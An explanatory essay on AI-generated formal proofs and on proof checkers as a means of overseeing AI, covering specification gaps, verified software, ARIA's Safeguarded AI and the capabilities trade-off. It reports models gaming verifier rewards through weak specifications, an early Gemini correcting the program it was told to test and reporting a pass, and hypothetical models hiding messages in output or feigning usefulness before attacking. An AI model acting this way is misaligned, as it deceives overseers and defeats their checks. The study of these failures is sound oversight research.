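The proof of the Riemann hypothesis depended on Lean much more heavily, because there was no paper for mathematicians to read. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, worked on it with Claude and released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge credited Claude with the decisive idea, which adapts a method for a simpler version of the problem. Alpöge also said he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He decided not to publish a draft in ordinary language,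 which ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled it, two tools had confirmed that it proved Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, and several checkers, including the formally verified con-leche, had accepted it.

Lean's error messages must also have guided the writing of the formal proof, since nobody could get 17 million lines to compile without reading them. It is less certain whether Lean helped Claude and Alpöge find the argument. Anthropic reports that Claude often formalizes new results while it is still working on them and appears to use the partial proofs to test its ideas, much as it uses numerical simulations. That would make Lean useful for discovery as well as for checking, although Anthropic does not report how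 much it helps.

| Project | Training reward | Guide during the work | Final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP | None added; Gemini's own training unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Not disclosed | Yes | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes | Not disclosed | For the formalization; unclear for the search | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis | Not disclosed | For the formalization; unclear for the search | Yes |

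The Riemann proof also involved much human expertise. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who compared Alpöge's repeated, expert-guided work with Claude to OpenAI's mass release of results in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The Fermat and Navier–Stokes projects are therefore better evidence of what general models can do with little mathematical help.

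### What would have happened without checker rewards

AI models would probably have produced gold-medal proofs in ordinary language even without formal proof checkers. DeepSeek reached that level by training a model on the judgements of a grader that had learned from human experts. The starting model's training data may have included some Lean, but the method doesn't require any.

AlphaProof, by contrast, depended on rewards from a proof checker. It learned by trying to prove about 80 million statements that came without proofs, and in 2024 nobody had shown that a language model could grade proofs reliably on that scale. DeepSeek-Prover and the other specialized provers of the period also depended on rewards from Lean.

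It is harder to say how much general models' skill in writing Lean depends on checker rewards. LongCat-Flash-Thinking and Nemotron 3 Nano learned it by imitating proofs from specialized provers, which had learned from Lean's checks of their proofs. Developers could instead have had a general model revise its proofs until Lean accepted them, then trained it on the results, but this also uses Lean to choose the training data. Some form of checker reward was probably needed to make models fluent in Lean this soon, but there is much less reason to think it was needed for the mathematical reasoning that makes this fluency useful.

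The large formalizations would have been impossible without a proof checker, but this doesn't mean that the models needed a checker reward. OpenAI's agents had finished their Navier–Stokes argument before the formalization began, so without Lean the main loss would have been time spent on refereeing. Refereeing can take a long time. Reviewers took two months to find the gap in Wiles's first proof, and Wiles needed another year to repair it. The loss would have been greater for the Riemann hypothesis, since no group of referees could realistically have read 250,000 pages.

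Some people see the Riemann proof as a warning about AI capabilities in general. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who expects the methods behind the proof to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says this kind of intelligence may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding.

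Yudkowsky could be right even if proof checkers aren't the cause. His argument is about tests in general, and an AI company can test a change to its training methods without Lean, by running an experiment and measuring the resulting model. His argument therefore supports concern about verifiable rewards as a whole more than about checker rewards in particular.

Checker rewards would deserve more of the credit if it turned out that Anthropic, Google or OpenAI had trained their general models heavily on Lean rewards and that this had improved the models' other reasoning. Future models will have more formal proofs to learn from, because Anthropic has published the whole Fermat proof on GitHub and any developer can now train a model on its 29,511 theorems.

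## What proof checkers offer to people overseeing AI

Mathematicians could accept the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it, because they knew what the statement meant and several checkers had accepted the proof. People overseeing AI systems could likewise accept software without reading the code, if they understood its specification and several checkers had accepted a proof that the code met it. This would be useful because AI models write code faster than anyone can review it.

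A person can write a specification, a formal statement of what a program must do, and have an AI model write the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A small checker then tests the proof, and the program goes into use only if the checker accepts the proof. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have called code that comes with such a proof *proof-carrying code*.

When a program comes with a formal proof that it meets its specification, the overseer needs to read only the specification and the definitions behind it, as with a mathematical proof. The model's motives don't affect the checker's verdict. Unlike a set of tests, a proof covers every input, including the ones an attacker would choose.

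In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), argues that the company supplying the AI should not control the verifier, because it would have a conflict of interest. He also recommends using several independent checkers, and the soundness bugs of 2026 justified this precaution. In October he told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that Lean had two verified checkers and would soon have a third.

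### A sorting program that returns nothing

The weak point in this design is the specification. Suppose an overseer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and requires only that the output be in order. A model could submit this:

```
def lazySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem lazySort_inOrder (xs : List Nat) :
    (lazySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := by
  simp [lazySort]
```

The program ignores its input and returns the empty list. `Pairwise (· ≤ ·)` means that each number in the list is less than or equal to every later one. An empty list has no numbers to compare, so it meets this condition and the proof is valid.

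The specification must therefore also require the output to have the same elements as the input. Even this needs care, because "the same elements" could mean that the same numbers appear, or that each appears the same number of times. The difference matters for a list with repeats, such as [3, 1, 3]:

| Output | In order | Same numbers appear | Each appears equally often |
|---|---|---|---|
| [] | Yes | No | No |
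| [1, 3] | Yes | Yes | No |
| [3, 1, 3] | No | Yes | Yes |
| [1, 3, 3] | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A correct specification combines the first and last conditions:

```
def IsSorter (f : List Nat → List Nat) : Prop :=
  ∀ xs, (f xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (f xs).Perm xs
```

`Perm` means that one list is a rearrangement of the other. Only a function that sorts correctly can satisfy `IsSorter`, but it might be too slow to use. For example, it could try every arrangement of the list until it found one in order, and 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements.

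Omissions like this can also be dangerous. De Moura's example is an encryption program whose running time varies slightly with the secret key. Its output is always correct, so it would satisfy a specification that covers only outputs. But an attacker who measures the running time could learn about the key. To rule this out, the specification has to cover timing as well.

When a good specification is hard to write, de Moura suggests that the overseer and the AI write a slow program that is obviously correct. The AI then writes a fast program and proves that the two always give the same result. This works well for sorting, where the simple program takes a few lines. It doesn't help if nobody can write even a slow program that is obviously correct.

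Models exploit weak specifications when training rewards them for it. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) used GRPO to train open-source models to write programs in Dafny, a programming language with an automatic verifier, with a reward based on whether the program compiled and the verifier accepted it. The reward rose from 2.2 to 58.1 per cent, but the models often exploited gaps in the specifications instead of writing the intended programs.

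Tan then removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their programs after seeing the verifier's feedback. The pass rate on the remaining tasks rose from 9.7 to 31.1 per cent. The two runs used different tasks and methods, so the difference doesn't show how much of the first gain came from cheating. Stricter proof checking would not have prevented this kind of cheating, because a program that exploits a weak specification does meet it.

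Even published benchmarks contain such gaps. *Proofs and Intuitions* (Feng and Sergey, 2026) reports finding specifications that required too little in 10 per cent of cases in leading benchmarks for verified code. Feng and Sergey used property-based testing, which tries many generated examples. For the sorting program, a tester could pair the input [3, 1, 3] with various wrong outputs and quickly discover that the first specification accepts []. Testing lets an overseer find gaps in a specification with little effort, although it can't show that the specification is complete.

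### Verified software in 2026

zlib is a compression library that a great many programs use. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit organization that develops Lean, had Claude convert it to Lean with little human guidance. Claude wrote a readable version of the program, ran it successfully on zlib's existing tests and then proved theorems about it. When de Moura described the project in February 2026, work was still under way on a faster version and a proof that it matched the readable one.

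The main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original:

decompress(compress(d, level)) = d

for every compression level and all data d smaller than one gigabyte. De Moura explains that the size limit has no practical purpose and was merely convenient for the proof. In a later version of the theorem, which appears in slides from Lean, the user chooses the limit.

This theorem has a gap similar to the one in the first sorting specification. It would also hold for two functions that leave the data unchanged and compress nothing. Other theorems cover parts of the program, such as how it encodes symbols, and the original test suite provides evidence that it behaves like zlib. An overseer who saw only the main theorem would know much less about the program.

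The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an independent test of the result. Its author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, then had Claude attack the program over a weekend. Claude ran the program about 105 million times on generated inputs, many deliberately malformed, and also used several standard tools for finding memory errors.

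It found no memory errors in the verified code, which is impressive because programs of this kind have a long history of them. But it found a serious error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest number that fits in 64 bits, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes and tries to read far more data into them. A ZIP file of only 156 bytes could trigger this if the size listed for its contents was enormous.

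Claude also found that a similar file could crash the program by making it request more memory than the computer had. This fault was in the code that reads ZIP archives, and nobody had proved anything about that code. Neither fault contradicts a theorem, so an overseer who relies on a proof also needs to know which parts of the running system the proof doesn't cover.

In a larger project, Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to help prove in Lean that the rules of a new borrow checker for Move are sound. Move is a language for programs that manage assets on a blockchain, and the borrow checker in its compiler rejects programs that could misuse references to stored data. The result was 39,000 lines long and took 27 working days. Without AI, the work would have taken an estimated five to six months, roughly four to five times as long, though nobody did it that way for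 comparison.

Claude repaired broken proofs, extended established patterns to new cases and handled routine arguments. The slides from Lean report that new proof strategies still needed human insight, and that reasoning about calls from one function to another took two days. In *Tracking Borrows with Regular Expressions*, Nowacki, Blackshear and colleagues (2026) tested the Lean version's working checker against the compiler that Move programmers use. The proof covers the Lean version, so the evidence that the real compiler behaves the same way comes from these tests.

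Other teams narrow this gap by translating the real code into Lean. Microsoft is doing this for SymCrypt, its main cryptographic library, using Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust programs. Engineers write ordinary Rust, and the proofs are updated as the code changes. A similar project aims to verify the messaging app Signal's protocol and Rust code. The guarantee then depends on the translator and the Rust compiler, but no longer on someone copying the program accurately by hand.

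### How often models succeed

These projects show what is possible with much effort on one program, but benchmarks give a better idea of how often a model succeeds on a typical task. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) introduced VeriCoding, in which a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. Models solved 82.2 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, 44.2 per cent in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 26.8 per cent in Lean.

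Dafny automates much of the routine proving, while a Lean proof has to supply more of the argument. The benchmark paper attributes the low score in Lean mainly to training that focused on mathematics instead of software. The models also received Lean's response only five times per task. All the models together solved just 7.6 per cent of one set of Lean tasks based on the numerical library NumPy.

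Tan tried to improve results in Lean without further training. Like LEAP, Tan's system splits a problem into smaller goals and repairs failed proofs using Lean's error messages. It also monitors progress so it can abandon an approach that isn't working.

| Test in Lean | Result |
|---|---|
| VeriCoding pilot set, direct repair of failed proofs | 46.2 per cent solved |
| VeriCoding pilot set, Tan's full system | 69.2 per cent solved |
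| VERINA, tasks that had remained unsolved | 7 of 42 solved |
| Dalek-Bench | Weak preliminary results |

VERINA is a larger set of verified programming tasks. Tan created Dalek-Bench from an effort to verify a cryptographic library that Signal uses, so its tasks come from a real codebase where one proof depends on many others. The system's poor results there suggest that success on short, separate tasks is a poor predictor of performance on real projects.

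VeriCoding's 2025 results are for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and newer models would probably do much better. On the narrower task of verifying Dafny programs, the best score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent in September 2025. In *Formal Verification Benchmarks Are the Key to Ironclad Software Infrastructure*, the software company Galois lists breaking problems into parts, repairing proofs and working on long tasks among the remaining weaknesses. It also wants benchmarks to cover more of what makes real software difficult, including ambiguous specifications, code that keeps changing and several processes running at once.

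A low success rate at proving programs correct is less of a problem for oversight than for productivity. If a model can't prove its program correct, the checker rejects it, and the overseer loses only the time and computation spent on the attempt. An overlooked gap in the specification is worse, because the checker accepts the program and the overseer relies on it.

### From programs to the physical world

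In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending proof-based guarantees from programs to the effects of AI systems on the world. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

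Suppose an AI controller fills a water tank that overflows at 10 metres. In the world model, customers draw between 0 and 1 metre of water each minute, and only they and the controller change the level. The specification requires the level to stay at or below 10 metres. The controller adds 1 metre in any minute that begins with the level at 8 metres or below, and otherwise adds nothing.

If the water level starts at 9 metres or below, it can never go above 9. From 8 or below, it can rise by at most 1 metre. Between 8 and 9, the controller adds no water, so the level can't rise. This argument covers every pattern of demand, for as long as the controller runs. But it doesn't cover rain, because the world model leaves rain out. If a storm adds 2 metres when the level is at 9, the tank overflows even though the proof is correct.

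Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding work on this idea through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple originally directed. It began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. The original plan included a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let other AI act in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials only with proven safety guarantees.

ARIA has since changed the plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency stopped choosing a team to develop specialized machine learning for the programme because general models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that team went to tools for modelling and proof instead.

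Nora Ammann then replaced Dalrymple as director, and he became an adviser. In the updated plan from May 2026 (*Safeguarded AI*), Ammann adds that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims mainly to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA also dropped a planned round of funding for applications in the physical world, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page from June.

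By December, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page was inviting proposals for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. Funded teams would work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team would try to break each system. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of its first cybersecurity competition, so it was too early to judge the results.

ARIA gives the speed of AI progress as its reason for these changes, not the difficulty of modelling the physical world. But the programme has moved to an area where world models are easier to write, because network protocols already have fairly exact rules, unlike hospitals or economies. The longer-term plan still includes physical systems, and several of the theory projects study ways to represent uncertainty about them.

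### Dickson's objections and Omohundro's replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* that strong guarantees about the physical world are out of reach for the foreseeable future. Much of the essay is a response to Dalrymple and colleagues, and to an earlier proposal for provably safe AI by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro. Omohundro replied in the discussion that followed.

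Dickson mainly argues that a proof concerns symbols, so it can't guarantee anything the symbols don't describe. Before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, a formal tool checked the landing software for certain internal faults, but it did not prove that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20 per cent of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

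Omohundro answered that physicists already know the basic laws that govern everyday events, and that engineers have good mathematical models of fluids, materials and machines. Proving something about a physical system also doesn't require simulating it in full. His example is an object on a spring, with mass m, stiffness k and position x, which moves according to m·x″ = −k·x. Its total energy,

E = ½m(x′)² + ½kx²,

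never changes, because the rate of change of E is x′(m·x″ + k·x), which is always zero. Since neither part of the energy can be negative, x can never exceed √(2E/k), however long the object keeps moving. ARIA's plan relies on a more general version of this idea, in which an AI searches for a quantity that limits a system's behaviour and a small program checks that it does.

Such a limit still depends on the equation being right for the system. Another participant doubted that the known laws account for every everyday event, and added that engineers use different approximations for different problems, often taken from experiments. Even if the laws are complete, this reliance on approximations makes Omohundro's appeal to fundamental physics less persuasive than the spring example, which is convincing because engineers understand springs well.

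People are much harder to model. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm someone, a world model would have to simulate a human body for years. In 2022, simulating 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell was at the limit of what researchers could do, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The model would also need detailed initial measurements. Misinformation may be harder still, because even a genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context.

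One reader objected that this misrepresents the proposal, which was to prove that a DNA synthesizer can't make *certain* pathogens. That narrower claim is about a machine, so proving it doesn't require simulating the human body. The reader is right about this example, but the proof would not cover a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to list.

Omohundro also stressed that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, rather than having to verify whatever already exists. When asked about neural networks, he agreed that the detailed behaviour of an intelligent system is hard to predict, so he proposed constraining what it can do. Important infrastructure would reject any request from an AI that came without a proof that the action obeyed the rules.

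Another participant replied that it is much easier to prove that a program is secure than to prove that it is harmless to everything else. A program might send a series of ordinary requests that trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To rule this out, the specification would need to describe every system the program could affect, including faults nobody has discovered yet. Requiring a proof of each action doesn't solve this, because somebody still has to write rules that define harm.

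Dickson also expected AI to help with the hard parts of this work only once it was superintelligent, which he thought would be too late. Omohundro cited predictions that AI would reach the level of a human PhD at theorem proving by 2026, and it did. But Dickson had already granted that AI would help with the proofs. His doubts were about the models and specifications, and better theorem proving does not supply a missing model, such as one of the human body.

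Another objection is that even a perfect proof and a perfect model don't show that the real system matches the model. An inspector can check a proof about a DNA synthesizer in minutes, but also needs to know that the machine in the room is the one in the proof, with no hidden parts or manufacturing defects. Users of a chatbot on a company's servers can't inspect the system at all. Ammann treats this as an open problem and hopes that methods from cryptography and supply-chain security will help.

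Dickson is more convincing about harms that depend on how people react, while Omohundro is more convincing about software and devices that engineers can design for verification. They may disagree less than the exchange suggests, since Dickson supports verifying software and Omohundro's main concern is protecting infrastructure. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly likes the idea of using AI to build verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on making AI itself safe.

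### Using formal tools to find informal errors

Most of the work that people want to oversee is in ordinary language. One way to apply a checker to it is to translate each claim into a formal statement, but this brings back the problem of statement fidelity. FoVer avoids translating the work under review by using formal tools, including the proof assistant Isabelle, to produce training data for a model that looks for errors.

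In FoVer, a language model writes step-by-step solutions to problems in formal logic and theorem proving, and formal verification tools label each step as right or wrong. For example, the tools would mark as an error a step concluding that Rex is a dog because all dogs are animals and Rex is an animal, since Rex could be a cat. A second model trains on these labels, which need no human graders, and then looks for errors in other reasoning. The FoVer paper reports that the second model also became better at judging reasoning outside formal logic and mathematics.

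This is encouraging because it gives a model practice at finding errors, which the provers tested by Ulusan and colleagues seemed to lack. The formal guarantee covers only the training labels, however, so when the model reviews a legal argument or a research plan, its verdict is informed but may be wrong. An overseer could reasonably use that verdict to decide which steps to read first, but not to justify skipping the rest.

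### Questions with no specification

A proof checker can't answer some of the questions that matter most to overseers, such as whether a model is honest, because nobody knows how to write the specification. If a model reports that it found no security flaws in a program, a proof might show whether the program contains a particular kind of flaw, but not whether the model believed its report. Proving that would require a formal definition of what a large neural network believes and a way to compare those beliefs with what the network writes.

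A proof checker also doesn't detect a model's intent. Two models could submit the same sorting program with the same proof, one to be useful and the other to win trust before a later attack. The checker would accept both, correctly, because the programs are identical. Intent matters more when the specification leaves the model a choice. The zlib format, for example, allows many compressed versions of the same file. A hostile program could hide a message in its choice of version and still meet a specification that only requires decompression to return the original data.

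Advice is hard to check with a proof partly because the right answer depends on the person asking. A proof could show that a recommended dose of a drug is below a stated maximum, but whether a patient should take the drug at all depends on facts about their health that no formal model captures, and on how they feel about the side effects.

Even when a specification can be written, somebody has to decide what it should require. De Moura observes that a specification for a voting system or an AI safety monitor contains value judgements. Writing it formally lets other people examine those judgements, but doesn't settle them. ARIA's programme includes research on how the people affected could take part in these decisions.

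Overseers will also be tempted to let AI write the specifications, especially for large systems. The checker does not protect against a specification that is subtly too weak, so overseers need to trust the model that drafts the specification far more than the one that writes the proof. Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving. The programme is therefore developing tools that show people unusual cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions before they approve a specification.

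Overseers can use verified software to limit what an AI agent can do, whatever its intentions. Amazon's Cedar, for example, is a language for rules about who may do what in a computer system. Its developers wrote a specification in Lean and test the production software against it. With such a verified system, a company could allow an agent to spend up to £100 a day and have a proof that the software will never approve more. Somebody would still have to check whether the agent was spending the money sensibly.

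## Whether verification work helps oversight more than it helps capabilities

A company can use the proof checker Lean to verify a spending limit that helps it control an AI agent, but an AI developer can also use Lean to train a more capable agent. Work on proof checkers could therefore leave overseers better or worse off, depending on which use it speeds up more.

### Comparing two kinds of progress

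*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes reducing the risks of new technology by changing the order in which inventions arrive. A government might delay an invention that increases a risk, or speed up defences, safety measures and safer substitutes. This works only if people can predict an invention's effects and influence its timing, which the paper finds is sometimes possible. The team's online forum summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and mentions *differential progress* as another name they considered. That name fits proof checkers well, because shared libraries and training methods matter here as much as new devices.

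Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, note that work meant to make AI safer may also make it more capable in general, a side effect they call a capabilities externality. For example, a model may become more truthful partly because it is more honest and partly because it knows more. They don't regard extra capability as bad in itself, since a more intelligent model can avoid more accidents, though it can also do more damage. They argue that safety research should improve safety by more than would have happened by default, and that researchers should measure a method's effect on both safety and general capabilities.

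Based on these ideas, one could judge a verification project by estimating how many months earlier it gives overseers an ability they need, and how many months earlier it gives AI systems an ability that makes them harder to oversee. If the project brings oversight forward by O months and capabilities by C months, oversight's lead changes by O − C months. Both estimates must be relative to what would have happened without the project.

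Suppose, using invented numbers, that a nonprofit releases a tool for finding gaps in specifications and a large set of practice problems. Overseers can then verify ordinary business software 12 months earlier. Developers also train on the problems, so AI systems reach some dangerous level of skill 4 months earlier. Oversight's lead grows by 8 months if nobody else was working on anything similar, but other assumptions give different results.

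| What would have happened without the project | Oversight brought forward (O) | Capabilities brought forward (C) | Change in oversight's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody releases anything similar | 12 months | 4 months | +8 months |
| A company releases an equally good tool one month later, without the problems | 1 month | 4 months | −3 months |
| Nobody releases a similar tool, but AI developers already have equally good problems | 12 months | 0 months | +12 months |

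If the company was about to release its tool, the project does harm, because overseers gain only a month while the problems still speed up training. The nonprofit may not know the company's plans. If p is the probability that nobody releases anything similar, and otherwise the company releases its tool, the expected change is 8p − 3(1 − p) = 11p − 3 months, which is positive when p is above about 27 per cent. The nonprofit could also avoid this risk by releasing the tool and keeping the problems private.

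Oversight's lead over capabilities, in months, is an incomplete measure of a project's effect. A project that brings both forward by six months doesn't change that lead, but it leaves six months less for passing laws or learning to tell whether a model is honest.

### Who built Lean, and why

Leonardo de Moura and Soonho Kong started writing Lean in 2013, when de Moura worked at Microsoft Research. *The Lean Theorem Prover (System Description)*, an early paper by de Moura, Kong and colleagues, describes Lean's aim as closing the gap between automatic provers and proof assistants that people direct by hand. In *The Making of Lean* (2025), de Moura says that he and Kong wanted a platform for verifying software, formalizing mathematics and building specialized languages. They kept the kernel small so that other people could easily write independent checkers. The small kernel, now the feature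 that matters most to people overseeing AI, therefore came from ordinary concerns about good design.

Mathlib began in 2017 as a community effort, and the Lean community's *Lean and its Mathematical Library* describes the project's purpose as building a unified library of formal mathematics.

Interest in AI capabilities helped Lean survive. In 2019 the project lost the manager who had protected it at Microsoft. Daniel Selsam, a researcher who had worked on Lean as an intern, then proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest to build an AI that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He chose Lean for the contest. The director of Microsoft Research loved the idea, and de Moura says Selsam saved the project. By early 2022 both OpenAI and Meta were using Lean to attempt the challenge.

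Microsoft's shift to AI then nearly ended its support for Lean. OpenAI showed GPT-4 to Microsoft's leaders in August 2022, and de Moura recalls that within a few months everything was about AI. During an economic downturn, Microsoft cancelled a position meant for Sebastian Ullrich, Lean's other main developer. De Moura left for Amazon in March 2023. That July, he and Ullrich founded the nonprofit Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), which now develops Lean. Its first donors included the Sloan Foundation, which had concluded that normal academic structures and incentives suited this sort of work poorly.

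The larger gifts came from people and companies with varied aims. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) covers the early gifts. The later ones appear in Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*, Harmonic's *Powering the Future of MSI with Inaugural $300,000 Donation to Lean FRO* and Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees*.

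| Donor | Gift | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Charles Hoskinson, 2021 | $20 million to Carnegie Mellon University | A research centre focused on Lean |
| Simons Foundation International | $5 million to the Lean FRO | Trust and collaboration in mathematics |
| Alex Gerko, 2025 | $5 million each to the Lean FRO and Mathlib | Mathematical research, including data and infrastructure for future AI tools |
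| Harmonic, an AI company, 2026 | $300,000 to the Lean FRO | Formal reasoning and mathematical AI |
| Amazon, 2026 | The largest gift in the Lean FRO's history | Wider use of proof, especially to keep AI agents within set limits |

Amazon's purpose is the closest to AI safety, although it is also commercial. Lean's listed sponsors also include the Beneficial AI Foundation, which employs AI safety researchers. Convergent Research, the Lean FRO's parent organization, has received money from the OpenAI Foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but that money may have gone to its other projects.

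AI companies and machine-learning researchers built many of the tools for training and testing provers. Google DeepMind started the Formal Conjectures collection and adapted Lean to run fast enough for AlphaProof. The history in Lean FRO's *About* also lists LeanDojo, an open-source toolkit that lets models interact with Lean and that appeared at a machine-learning conference in 2023.

Most of the people who built and paid for Lean weren't trying to make AI safer, so it is a poor example of safety work that accidentally sped up capabilities. It is still useful for predicting what safety-motivated work would do, because a library of theorems trains a model equally well whoever paid for it. A safety group that extended Mathlib, Lean's main library, should expect the same effect on capabilities as any other group that did the same work.

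Lean's history doesn't show how much difference safety funding makes, or whether safety researchers would choose different projects. Mathematicians, Amazon and AI companies already support Lean, so one more donor to its general development probably changes little for either oversight or capabilities. A donor can make more difference by funding work that these supporters neglect. ARIA reasoned this way in 2025 when it dropped its plan for specialized machine learning.

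### Autoformalization as a path to general AI

If learning formal mathematics leads to general intelligence, almost any improvement to Lean has a large effect on capabilities. Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, argued for this connection in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He imagined an AI that learns to formalize ordinary mathematics, ideally from unlabelled text and with little human help. A system that taught itself to do this well would have learned both to understand language and to reason strongly, because the task requires both. Szegedy expected such a system to be capable of sophisticated reasoning in every area of mathematics and computer science, with benefits for writing software too.

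The claim in the title goes further than this, and so does Szegedy's prediction that automated systems will rival humans in general reasoning in the coming years, and that autoformalization is the fastest way to get there. A member of a mailing list for the proof assistant Agda quoted the prediction at the time (mechvel, 2020, *Agda and machine learning*).

The prediction about general reasoning has held up better than the prediction about how AI would achieve it. Large language models learned to reason mainly from ordinary text and code, and translating mathematics into Lean became one of many things they could do. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022), including Szegedy, already used such models for the translation in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*. They also argued that success would advance formal verification, program synthesis and AI together, which helps explain why the effects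 on oversight and capabilities are hard to separate.

An experiment from 2025 also suggests that general ability came first. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Mike Dodds describes using Claude Code, a general programming agent, to formalize a paper he had co-written on concurrent programs. Specialized provers had not helped him much, because proving individual theorems was only a small part of the work. Claude Code could also choose definitions, divide up theorems and work out why a proof had failed. It wrote 2,535 lines of Lean and got about halfway, though Dodds thought he would have been faster by hand. He attributes its success to planning, software engineering and ordinary mathematics, but thinks Anthropic probably also trained it on Lean problems.

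Amazon's account of its donation supports Szegedy more directly. Byron Cook and Shawn Bice of Amazon Web Services told Computer Weekly that Lean had "a pivotal role in the development of AI reasoning capabilities", because training on formal proofs had produced models that make fewer errors. They gave no figures, and published experiments have found little clear transfer from formal proof to other reasoning. If Cook and Bice are right, Amazon's gift also affects capabilities more than its stated purpose suggests.

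### Using AI without trusting it

Supporters of formal oversight want to use models' growing skill at writing proofs. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposes using a powerful neural network to write verified code, then running the code instead of the network. He says that checking the result takes only about 300 lines of Python. ARIA started from a similar position. Its *Safeguarded AI clarification questions* argues that testing will not be reliable enough for AI systems that can exploit situations beyond human experience, and that mathematical proof is an underexplored alternative.

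On this view, some of the gain from better provers goes to oversight. Tegmark reports that automatic verification's success rate rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year, which makes verified code easier for everyone to produce. Tegmark also conjectures that people can extract a growing share of a network's knowledge as it becomes more intelligent, so superintelligent AI might be easier to control than expected.

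The conjecture is untested, and much useful knowledge may never fit into a program with a clear specification. Nothing stops a company from using the verified code and also deploying the network directly, and it will have a strong commercial reason to do both. Proofs that are easy to produce give people a way to avoid trusting an AI system, but someone still has to require them to use the proofs that way.

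Some engineers who work on formal methods and AI security worry about a more ambitious plan to build superintelligence by rewarding AI for reasoning that a proof checker accepts. They warn that formal work can be sloppy too. In one of their tests, they asked an early version of Gemini to write a test for a faulty sorting program. Gemini corrected the program, tested the corrected version and reported that it had passed. A model could similarly write a proof about a corrected program instead of the original, and the checker would accept it because the proof would be valid for the corrected program.

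The engineers also point out that proof assistants were not designed to resist a determined attacker. Agda's public list of bugs that allow a proof of a false statement had 74 resolved entries and 9 open ones when they wrote.

One reader replied that proof assistants are still much closer to being secure than anything else. Repairing them looks like a promising way to get a reward that a model can't cheat. The reader blamed Lean's weaknesses on a lack of effort rather than any basic difficulty, and the engineers largely agreed.

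The events of 2026 mostly support this reply. Lean's developers quickly fixed the kernel bugs, and Breitner and others built verified checkers. But even a perfect kernel would not have caught Gemini's substitution, because Gemini answered the wrong question. A reward that models can't cheat is also very useful for making them more capable. When Meituan's prover learned to get invalid proofs accepted, the company repaired the reward and continued training. The reply is a good reason to prefer proof checkers to other rewards, but it doesn't show that improving the checkers helps oversight more than capabilities.

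### The earlier dispute over human feedback

Safety researchers have had a similar dispute about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers at OpenAI developed it partly as a first step towards aligning AI with human wishes. Hendrycks and Mazeika use it to illustrate capabilities externalities, in which safety work also improves capabilities. Users prefer smarter models, so training a model to please them can amount to making it more intelligent.

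A researcher who had led some of the work on RLHF at OpenAI defended it in 2023. He argued that more ambitious safety methods build on RLHF, and that researchers could not study its failures properly until somebody had made it work. He also argued that companies would have developed it eventually, because it makes models more useful. He thought that safety researchers usually contribute little to capabilities, since they are few and aren't trying to advance them. His wild guess was that his own work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

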